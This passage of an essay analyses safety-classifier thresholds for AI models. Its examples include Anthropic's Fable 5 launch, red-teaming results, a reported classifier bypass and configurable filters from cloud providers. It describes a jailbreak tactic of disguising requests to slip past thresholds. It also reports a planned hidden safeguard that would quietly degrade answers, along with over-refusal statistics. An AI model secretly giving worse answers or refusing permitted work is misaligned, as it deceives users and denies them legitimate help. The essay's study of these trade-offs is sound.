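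Its 0.05% flag rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that answers more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. It took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that answered all eight.

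| | 2025 prototype | 2025 practical version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Test for missed harm | Over 3,000 hours of red-teaming | 5,681 automated attacks | About 1,736 hours of red-teaming |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Under 5% succeeded | No universal jailbreak, one high-risk vulnerability |
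| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 points more conversations | 0.05% of queries |

Anthropic's refusal rates of 0.38% for its earlier system and 0.05% for its new one are not directly comparable, although Cunningham and colleagues compare them. The first is a share of conversations and the second a share of queries, and the systems cover different weapons. In a fairer comparison, the researchers rebuilt the earlier design and found that it refused 0.073% of production queries, so the new system refuses about a third fewer. The reduction in computing is clearer, since the new system needs only 3.5% of the extra computing that the rebuilt one did.

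The 198,000 attempts also provide less evidence about missed harm than their number might suggest. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt system. If the new system were no better, they would find about 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This assumes that attempts are independent and the attackers equally skilled, which is doubtful. Bounty participants also found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate design, but experts outside the programme later found some with automated tools and substantial effort.

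### Requests, sessions, topics and people

The same number of refusals can look trivial or serious depending on the denominator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has 10,000 users who each have ten sessions of ten requests, which makes a million requests. Its classifier wrongly refuses 500 of them. In one case, the refusals are spread randomly across all users. In the other, 450 of the refusals fall on the 500 requests made by five toxicologists.

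| Measure | Refusals at random | Refusals concentrated on toxicologists |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Sessions with a refusal | about 0.5% | about 0.1% |
| Users who meet a refusal | about 5% | about 0.55% |
| Toxicologists' requests refused | about 0.05% | 90% |

Counting sessions or users makes the second case look better because the same five people receive so many of the refusals. Only the last row shows that those five can hardly use the product. A developer that tunes its threshold to the overall rate could therefore shut out a small profession without noticing.

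Classifiers and models concentrate their errors on certain kinds of request. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions (6.4%). Thirteen of those were privacy questions about fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number, and GPT-4 refused 52% of that type. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more for chemistry questions than for traffic in general. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. A biologist could have learned little from Claude Fable 5's overall fallback rate at launch, because the classifier blocked almost all biology questions.

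The rate of missed harms also depends on the denominator. The same result can be reported as one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which sounds negligible, or as one person getting past the system after 30 hours of work.

Even tests of the same classifier can use different denominators. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), one early partner, fal, found that reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. Another, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The 72% is precision, measured over flagged images, and the 90% is recall, measured over actual cases. A third partner, invideo AI, reported that one in four flagged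 cases led to a ban, a rate that also depends on its own rules for bans.

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. That would be a large reduction in false alarms, but the estimate doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss.

### Why misses attract more attention

A missed harm can leave a victim and a transcript that journalists can publish. After a wrongful refusal, the user usually rephrases the question or tries another product, and may never learn that the refusal was a mistake. The developer's records contain every refusal but no list of missed harms. The developer could therefore investigate wrongful refusals at any time, but it faces much less outside pressure to do so than to investigate missed harms.

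Fear of scandal also discourages companies from publishing how often their classifiers miss harm. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) name criticism and even legal liability as a major obstacle to openness about child-safety classifiers. Unless the law requires publication, a company that reports its misses may look worse than competitors that miss more but publish nothing.

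Counts of discovered harm can also mislead. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) points out that reports to child-safety hotlines may rise when more organisations get good detection tools, even if abuse has not increased. ROOST makes free tools of this kind.

Publishing test results can push developers to reduce wrongful refusals. After Röttger and colleagues released early results on Llama 2, Meta's researchers removed the model's standing instructions in response to this and other criticism. The model then fully refused 14% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 38%.

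### One threshold, different error rates

A single threshold can also produce very different error rates across groups of people. OpenAI released its child-abuse image classifier with a model card, a document that describes how a model works, its test results and its weaknesses. ROOST calls the card the first for any classifier of this type. Rodriguez and colleagues report from the card that the main detection signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged as Black and 10% to 16% of the others.

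The model card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children. Real-world rates may differ from those in the test set, and US racial categories are a crude way to describe how people look. Rodriguez and colleagues add that other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products do better.

OpenAI could make the threshold stricter for all images until the classifier caught 85% of the harmful images tagged as Black, but the classifier would then flag more harmless images across all groups. Better training data might narrow the gap without increasing these wrongful flags.

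Language models' own refusals also vary with the group a prompt mentions. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its average on the same benchmark. A related model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. The model Airavata gave harmful answers to 9% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in the study.

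OpenAI has tried to reduce this kind of bias in its moderation classifier by generating training sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". It labelled the sentences hateful when the subject was a group like Latinos and safe when the subject was something like a black blanket. This reduced the bias somewhat and made the classifier better at detecting hate in general.

Error rates can also vary between places that share a language. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested safety classifiers on 665 prompts, mostly from Taiwanese chatbot conversations and a popular discussion board. Taiwanese annotators had labelled 20% of the prompts harmful, and Llama Guard 3 missed 43.6% of those. About 69% of the missed prompts used a local style of phrasing an insult or a dangerous suggestion as idle gossip. Some others used Taiwanese Hokkien slang that the classifier didn't recognise.

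By contrast, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in strict mode flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics. One asked the chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. This is ordinary political discussion in Taiwan, though it may be sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places.

Chu and colleagues made TWGuard by training Llama Guard 3 further on about 16,000 Taiwanese prompts. Recall rose from 56.4% to 94.0%, and the false positive rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. However, the comparison favours TWGuard because its training and test prompts came from the same collection and the same annotators.

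Qwen3Guard also has a looser mode that treats "controversial" prompts as safe, which cuts its false positives by about two-thirds. An operator in Taiwan could use it to allow more political discussion, but it would also loosen the filter on every other controversial subject.

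## What happens when the developer fixes the threshold?

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has no mode with looser safety classifiers. A business that builds on the model can decide what its product does after a classifier raises a flag, but only Anthropic can change how readily the classifiers do so. In the five months after the model's launch in June 2026, Anthropic revised its safeguards several times under pressure from AI researchers, the US government and its own customers.

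### A deliberately strict launch

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new class of models with exceptional hacking skills, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. With Fable 5 it tried to offer that class of model to everyone. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. Fable 5's classifiers send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected distillation (training one model on another's answers), to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch announcement of June 9, Anthropic described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal" and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

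Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and it was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, its new models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. Researchers use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus.

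In the system card for the two models, Anthropic (2026) explains that it also wanted to launch sooner, so it put the classifiers' robustness and coverage first and planned to improve their precision afterwards. It later said that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. How much a wrongful fallback harms a user depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic's defence relies on a comparison with the day before the launch, and a biologist who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 is no worse off than they were then. Most of the complaints rely on a comparison with an unrestricted Fable, which would leave the biologist much better off.

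The same false positive could slightly weaken an answer in one product and stop a task in another. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable, Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus automatically, but businesses that reached Fable through the API, the interface for other companies' software, got a refusal by default. Bricken, Murag and Grace warn in Anthropic's developer guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026), that a business has to request the fallback on every call, including retries and calls by secondary agents.

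Some early flags were plainly mistakes. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a switch to Opus. By the time the article came out, Fable answered the question normally.

### Hidden and visible safeguards

The system card also disclosed a safeguard that would make Fable give a subtly worse answer, without telling the user, if a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile".

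On the evening of June 10, Anthropic gave up the secrecy and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. It also apologised for the original choice and explained it in a statement that Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). People can probe a visible safeguard to find its edges, so building one that withstands probing takes time. A hidden safeguard gives them no signal, so the developer can target it narrowly and, Anthropic argued, produce very few false positives. After choosing visibility, the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

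This is a real trade-off, but secrecy also makes the promised low error rate hard to check. Users can report a fallback they can see, but if they quietly get a worse answer, they may blame their own code or not notice. Each hidden error probably does more damage too, because a user who doesn't know about the switch may rely on the bad answer. The harm extends beyond the 0.03%, since any user who gets a poor answer has reason to wonder whether it was deliberate. Lambert wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" is misaligned. A visible safeguard could easily do less harm overall than a hidden one, even if it affected more requests.

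Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether.

### Testers who could not tell what they were testing

Organisations that benchmark AI models couldn't always tell whether Fable or Opus had answered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects their reports. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its main index and counted Opus's answers as Fable's. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the classifiers intervened in about 35% of tasks, and the switch to Opus appeared only in a separate log. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its private tests because Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days to study attacks and false positives, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

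Vals AI published its scores both ways:

| Vals AI's test | Opus answers flagged questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, 2nd place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The gap on GPQA Diamond means that the classifiers flagged at least 37% of the exam's questions. Opus answered enough of those questions correctly to keep the combined score in second place, which shows how little performance can drop when a fallback is in place. A business that hadn't set up fallback would have gotten performance closer to 94th place. The overall index hardly moved because it averages GPQA Diamond with other tests, and an average refusal rate can similarly hide the fact that one profession can barely use the product.

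*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* also objects that any score describes "a moving target", because Anthropic can retune the classifiers whenever it likes. Anthropic could largely solve this by numbering each version of the classifiers and publishing that version's refusal rates by subject.

### The export controls

On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

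Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. The company published a diagram of its safety margin to explain why Fable's classifiers were meant to block such work anyway.

The diagram arranges requests in a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities, in between. With a perfect classifier, the boundary could sit exactly where the ambiguous requests begin. Anthropic sets it closer to the benign end, and the gap between the two is the safety margin. Fable 5's margin was much larger than any earlier Claude model's.

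A later post by Anthropic gives examples. The classifiers are meant to always block ransomware and other malware. They are also meant to block exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), even though security professionals do both every day, because the classifiers can't detect who has permission. Scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find are lower-risk. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. Installing security patches and debugging are benign, and the classifiers aren't meant to block them, though they sometimes do.

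The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that disguising a request in a certain way lowers its score by 0.4. A harmful request that would have scored 0.8 now scores 0.4, which gets it past a threshold of 0.5 but not a threshold of 0.2. The same disguise would get a borderline request past the stricter threshold by lowering its score from 0.5 to 0.1, but that request is much less dangerous. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers did roughly this, getting requests in the margin past the classifier but not the harmful requests beyond it.

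A wide margin therefore makes serious failures rarer but embarrassing ones more common. Every request that slips into the margin counts as a bypass, even if the answer helps nobody do harm, and people outside the company may not distinguish it from a serious failure. Anthropic was judging its own safeguards when it called this failure minor. It also reports that government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extremely strong.

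On June 26 the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic did not publish how many more routine coding and debugging requests the new classifier flags.

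Anthropic estimated that the classifier's miss gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, yet the company lost its best public model for almost three weeks. A developer that fears another suspension has a reason to set a stricter threshold than the harm to the public would justify.

### Loosening from August to November

By August, the pressure on Anthropic was to block less. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the over-blocking as a running joke and reports that some harmless sessions had stopped mid-task. On August 7, Anthropic announced the rewritten rules and retrained classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and teach biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable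 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the model can search for software vulnerabilities but still can't develop exploits for them. It also says users of Anthropic's coding tool should see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists these changes among several that addressed customers' concerns. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

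Anthropic has presented both percentages in more than one way. The Fable 5.1 announcement describes a 60% drop in false positives in one place and a 60% drop in interventions in another. These aren't the same, because some of the drop comes from permitting vulnerability searches that the old rules restricted. Anthropic first gave 85% as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks and later as the fall in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Neither number measures how many more harmful requests now get through.

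Anthropic states in the Fable 5.1 system card that it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, but also that the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Both can be true if the classifier has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The claims are also easier to reconcile because the card defines a false positive as a use "the classifier is not intended to block", so a harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose might not count.

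Anthropic kept the same division in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026). Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations that need more access can apply to use Mythos 5.2 through recently expanded verified-access programmes.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch of Fable 5 | New classifiers, a broader policy on biology and a larger safety margin |
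| June 10 | End of hidden safeguards | What happens after a flag, with further work on the classifiers to follow |
| June 12 | Export controls | No classifier setting, but nobody could use the model |
| June 30 | Response to Amazon's report | The classifier |
| August 7 | Biology update | The policy and the classifier |
| September 1 | Launch of Fable 5.1 | The policy on finding vulnerabilities, the classifier and the margin |
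| November 9 | Launch of Fable 5.2 | Wider access to the less restricted model |

Anthropic did not announce any of these steps as simply a change of threshold. The two changes to the margin come closest, but Anthropic could have made them by changing either the threshold or the labels on the training examples, which can have the same effect. Fixing the threshold therefore does little to keep a classifier's behavior constant. An operator who checked only whether the threshold had changed would have missed most of the changes to Fable 5.

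### The case for developer control

As in the example of the clinic and the botulinum toxin, operators have little reason to accept extra refusals to protect people who never use their product. The developer isn't the victim either, but it has more at stake than any one operator, because a single reported bypass can cause every operator to lose access to the model. Critics can accept this and still ask why a private company should decide on the public's behalf. The argument supports control by someone who answers to the potential victims, and whether a developer does depends on the law and its regulators. The argument also applies only to harms that spread beyond the product's own users.

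A second advantage is that the developer can see attacks across all its customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system in which Claude gives a short safety assessment of a conversation after each of its answers. Since June, the system has helped Anthropic find large-scale misuse that other methods missed and improve its other classifiers. An operator that sees only its own traffic could easily miss a campaign spread over many products.

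The system's measured accuracy is less informative about the threshold. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two automated systems, which may share blind spots. A 1% false positive rate would also be far too high for automatic blocking, because if 100 in a million conversations were harmful, the system would wrongly flag about 10,000 others. The results are more useful for deciding which conversations people should review.

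An opponent could also point out that the developer can pass on what it learns by giving operators the improved classifier and still letting them choose their own thresholds. But a new jailbreak would keep working on some products until the last operator had responded. Anthropic is already moving some of the oversight to its customers. Under a system it began introducing in autumn 2026, businesses keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts and by default carry out any human review themselves. Anthropic says automated detection still works across this data. If so, central monitoring may not require a central archive.

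The third argument is that competition between operators can weaken thresholds. If 999 of 1,000 operators choose a strict threshold and one chooses a lenient one, an attacker can use the lenient one. That operator may also win customers from the rest, giving them a reason to loosen their own settings. A developer can prevent this by fixing the threshold, but only among operators using its own model. Perla's users could send their requests to another company's model, and Amazon's researchers could have found the same vulnerabilities with several rival models. Developers can also compete by loosening their thresholds. Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, which would address this competition better than any one company's threshold could.

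### The case against it

A single threshold can't suit every customer. Vals AI found that Fable, at launch, refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. This mattered little to most customers but made the model close to useless for a biotech company. Anthropic's classifier has little of the information that such a company has about its staff's work.

Anthropic answers that this kind of context is easy to fake. A state weapons programme can describe its work as vaccine research, since making some vaccines normally involves growing a dangerous pathogen. Attackers would lie about their purpose if that were enough to loosen the safeguards. This is a good reason to check identities before making exceptions, as Anthropic's verified-access programmes do. But those programmes leave out honest users who haven't been approved or can't apply. When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations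 could use its less restricted version.

Commercial motives are another worry, though they can favour either stricter or looser settings. Anthropic accepted more wrongful refusals so that it could launch Fable sooner. It reduced them while customers were complaining and, as Axios noted, while observers expected it to file for a stock market listing. The timing alone doesn't show whether the later changes helped safety, harmed it or made no difference. Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations before it released Fable 5.1, and reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. That is reassuring about the worst failures, but it doesn't measure how many smaller misses the looser settings allow.

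The developer's commercial motives do some good, because a developer that never lost customers over wrongful refusals would have little reason to reduce them. Operators have commercial motives too, and theirs are more one-sided, since they rarely suffer much when the classifier misses harmful content. Concern about the developer's motives is therefore a better reason for outside checks on the developer than for letting operators set the threshold.

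The weakest part of the arrangement is that users can't appeal. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a user whose legitimate work keeps getting blocked can edit the message, switch to an Opus model or send feedback, which Anthropic uses to narrow the safeguards. Anthropic doesn't promise to review the individual case. Users also pay for some wrongly refused requests. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that it blocked before any output, but by September it charged for those blocked by the classifiers for biology, distillation or frontier model development. It said that the charge was meant to disrupt coordinated attacks and that its false positive rates were lowest in these categories, but it didn't give the rates.

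A detailed ruling on every refusal would help attackers learn where the boundary lies. The developer could still review a sample of disputed refusals and publish the error rate, or have a person reply to verified professionals. Public criticism can substitute for an appeal. It ended the hidden safeguards in about a day, but the critics included well-known researchers with large audiences. A hospital pharmacist with the same complaint would probably have waited much longer.

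### Whom do the distillation classifiers protect?

Most of Fable's classifiers guard against harms that any responsible company would want to prevent. The distillation classifier also protects Anthropic's business, because a rival that trains on Fable's answers can sell a model with similar abilities without paying to develop them.

Anthropic's safety argument is that someone could train a near-frontier model on Fable's answers and release it without adequate safeguards, which would let people misuse abilities that Anthropic had kept behind its classifiers. Anthropic adds that distillers often work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts, and that some train models in authoritarian countries.

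The first step is weaker than it looks, because Fable's other classifiers already block many of its most dangerous answers. A distiller mainly gets general skill at coding and reasoning. That could still make the copy better at hacking, but Anthropic itself says this route to harm is indirect. Distillation causes commercial damage more directly.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for restricting frontier model development. It worried that Fable would speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but who may lack comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, drew the opposite conclusion in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. He argued that if the aim is to slow down AI that improves itself, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it.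 Anthropic could answer that it trusts its own safeguards more than its rivals', but the classifier sorts requests by subject and doesn't assess the sender's safeguards, so careful and reckless laboratories get the same fallback.

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Safety alone would be no reason to forbid this to a rival with excellent safeguards. The classifiers probably protect the public to some extent, but their benefit to Anthropic is more certain.

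The threshold that the cost rule gives depends on whose losses from a miss are counted. If Anthropic includes its own lost revenue, it will accept more wrongful refusals than the danger to the public justifies. Outsiders can't see whether it does, and a combined fallback rate for all subjects wouldn't help them find out. They would need separate error rates for distillation and frontier model development, and some evidence of how much harm those two classifiers prevent.

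## What happens when the customer sets the threshold?

Anthropic keeps control of Fable's thresholds, but some other companies let business customers adjust theirs. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to models with adjustable filters, and OpenAI offers a free classifier whose scores operators can use as they like.

### The settings on offer

Microsoft's main filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, Microsoft blocks content rated medium or high in each category. Any customer can make a filter one level stricter or more lenient, but turning one of these filters off requires approval. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, in early 2025 only "managed" customers could apply for this, and Microsoft wasn't accepting new managed customers. Yet any customer could turn off the jailbreak filter without approval.

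Google's Gemini API has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. *Safety settings* explains that the filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later because the models themselves are safe enough for most uses. Other protections are always on, and *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms they cover. Weapons also appear in the adjustable "dangerous content" category, so an operator can't easily tell which requests about weapons its setting affects.

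Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails sort content by how confident the classifier is that it is harmful. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes four filter strengths, from "None" to "High". Operators can also have the filter detect harmful content without acting on it. *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, from the software company Turbot, lists the defaults in Amazon's console as medium for the five categories of harmful content and high for prompt attacks.

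OpenAI's moderation scores leave the most decisions to the operator. OpenAI advises operators to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, under which they might send a message to a human reviewer instead of blocking it. If the model streams its answer, the scores for that answer arrive only once it is complete, so an operator that shows users the text as the model writes it can't use them to stop a harmful answer partway through.

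| Service | What the setting measures | Strictest setting | Most lenient setting that still blocks | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Severity | Low | High | Medium |
| Gemini API | Probability | Block most | Block few | Off |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Probability | High | Low | Medium for most categories |
| OpenAI moderation | Probability | Any score the operator chooses | Any score the operator chooses | OpenAI's own verdict |

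"High" is the strictest setting on Bedrock and the most lenient on Foundry, so a company that moved from one to the other and kept the same word would reverse its policy. *OpenGuardrails* similarly labels its most lenient threshold, 0.7, as "high" sensitivity, even though high sensitivity is supposed to mean a stricter filter.

### Probability and severity

The Gemini API's filters block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of how severe it is. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may be more likely to count as unsafe, although the second describes something worse. In that case, the filters would be more likely to block the first.

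The difference matters more when the stakes are less equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a homework app receives these two messages, and that wrongly refusing either would do one unit of harm:

| Message | Chance that it is harmful | Harm if it is | Threshold under the cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly-sounding insult | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| A vague question that may be about poisoning someone | 10% | 100 | about 1% |

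A filter that blocks anything with at least a 50% chance of being harmful stops the insult and lets the question about poison through. A filter that blocks only severe content might do the reverse. The rule that lowers the threshold as the possible harm grows would block both.

An operator with a probability setting can partly account for severity by choosing stricter thresholds for the worse categories. But a category such as "dangerous content" includes both minor and deadly dangers, and one threshold applies to all of them. Google also offers Gemini through its Agent Platform, which returns separate scores for probability and severity, so an operator there could combine them in its own filter. The operator would need the setting that disables blocking but still returns ratings, because turning the filter off removes the ratings too.

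The effect of a severity setting depends heavily on how the provider defines each level. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who is struggling with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. An operator that chose the strictest setting to protect vulnerable teenagers could therefore block messages from those asking for help.

Microsoft's medium level for violence includes instructions for hurting someone, but also historical references to genocide that don't endorse it. (The definitions also list history among the contexts that can make violent words safe, so the boundary is unclear.) If the default setting blocks part of a lesson on the Holocaust, the operator of a history app can allow medium-severity violence, but the filter will then stop blocking the instructions too, because a threshold can't separate content with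 the same rating.

### Classifiers designed for tuning

*OpenGuardrails* lets an operator change both the threshold and the list of forbidden categories with every request. Wang and Li suggest that a bank might focus on data leaks and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing platform might turn off the filter for political content. Their classifier's average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on English prompts was 87.1%, compared with 85.1% for the next best. But Wang and Li report only one result for each benchmark and don't compare the 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 thresholds. The results are evidence that the classifier is good, but an operator can't use them to predict the effect of moving the threshold.

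In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested different levels of strictness. Their classifier gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, meant to reflect severity, with suggested thresholds of 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate and 60 for lenient. To train it, they had a language model score examples using written criteria, then rescaled the scores so that examples already labelled safe fell between 0 and 40 and those labelled harmful between 40 and 100. After rescaling, the model's ratings agreed with those of human annotators on 72% of prompts and 65% of answers. An operator that sets the threshold at 40 is therefore relying on a language model's interpretation of someone else's criteria, which often differs from the human annotators' interpretation.

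The test set has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 answers, sorted into five levels from benign to extreme. The strict test counts everything above benign as harmful, while the lenient test counts only the top two levels. For most of the rival classifiers, the researchers chose a separate threshold for each test using a small set of labelled examples. They gave GPT-5 written instructions for each level of strictness instead. These are the F1 scores on prompts, with a last row calculated from the mix of test items:

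| System | Strict | Moderate | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, suggested thresholds | 80.6% | 83.6% | 76.6% |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0% | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7% | 54.0% | 56.6% |
| Flagging everything | 66.7% | 54.5% | 40.0% |

Llama Guard 3 did no better on the strict test than a system that flags every prompt. Tuning its threshold couldn't make it detect mild harms that it hadn't learned to separate from harmless text.

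Qwen3Guard's F1 score falls from 83.0% on the strict test to 67.1% on the lenient one, which Ding and colleagues interpret as a sign that it handles changes in strictness poorly. Part of the fall probably comes from the share of prompts that count as harmful, which is half on the strict test but only a quarter on the lenient one. F1 tends to fall as harmful items become rarer. A classifier that caught 83% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 17% of harmless ones on both tests would score 83% on the strict test and 71% on the lenient one. Comparing classifiers on the same test avoids this problem, and FlexGuard with tuned thresholds beats Qwen3Guard by one point on the strict test and 11 on the lenient one.

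Tuning FlexGuard's thresholds on labelled examples raised its average F1 on prompts by only 1.5 points over the suggested settings, so well-chosen presets may give an operator without test data most of the benefit. However, the tuning examples came from the same collection as the test, all the texts were in English, and harmful items were far more common than in most live traffic. Ding and colleagues advise operators to recalibrate the thresholds for their own policies, and warn that adjustable moderation could make censorship easier.

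### When the filter changes and the setting doesn't

In January 2026, Lee reported in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* that Microsoft's filter had stopped blocking two Korean questions at LG Electronics. The filter had previously rated them highly violent but now rated them low, although LG hadn't changed its settings. One question asked for the latest IT news and the other for news about the situation in Yemen.

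Both questions look harmless, so the new ratings seem more accurate. But LG couldn't tell whether the filter had become better at recognising harmless questions or less sensitive to violence in general. Lee asked whether Microsoft had changed the scoring model and whether customers could see a record of changes. A week later, a Microsoft moderator wrote in a summary that support staff had supplied settings that blocked the "sensitive prompts" and that the customer considered the case resolved. The summary didn't cover whether the model had changed.

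A single report isn't enough to establish that an update was responsible. Language may also have contributed. Microsoft trained and tested these filters on eight languages, not including Korean, and warns that quality may vary in others.

OpenAI tried to reduce this drift by calibrating its scores. It promised in its 2024 announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, that thresholds chosen for one model should work "very similarly" with later ones. Its current warning about recalibration is more cautious. The problem may not have arisen yet, since the information sheet OpenAI published in June 2026 still describes a model from September 2024.

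Even perfect calibration wouldn't keep a filter's behaviour constant when the model is replaced. Suppose an old model gives 1,000 requests a score of 0.3, and 300 of them are harmful. A better model gives 600 of these requests a score of 0.05, of which 30 are harmful, and the other 400 a score of 0.675, of which 270 are harmful. Both models are calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.5 the operator goes from blocking none of the requests to blocking 400. This is probably an improvement, although the filter now blocks 130 harmless requests that it used to allow.

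Operators that rely on a provider's defaults have even less control. A contributor to OpenAI's developer forum points out in *Understanding category_scores moderation values* that the company doesn't publish the thresholds behind its moderation verdicts. Google's defaults depend on the model, so moving from an older Gemini model to a newer one could switch off the extra filters for an operator that has never chosen a setting.

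An operator can detect drift by running the same few hundred test messages through the filter every week. LG did something like this by accident when it noticed that two familiar questions now passed. The operator still has to work out whether to move its threshold, and the provider may change the model again before the operator has finished.

### Customers take over the review

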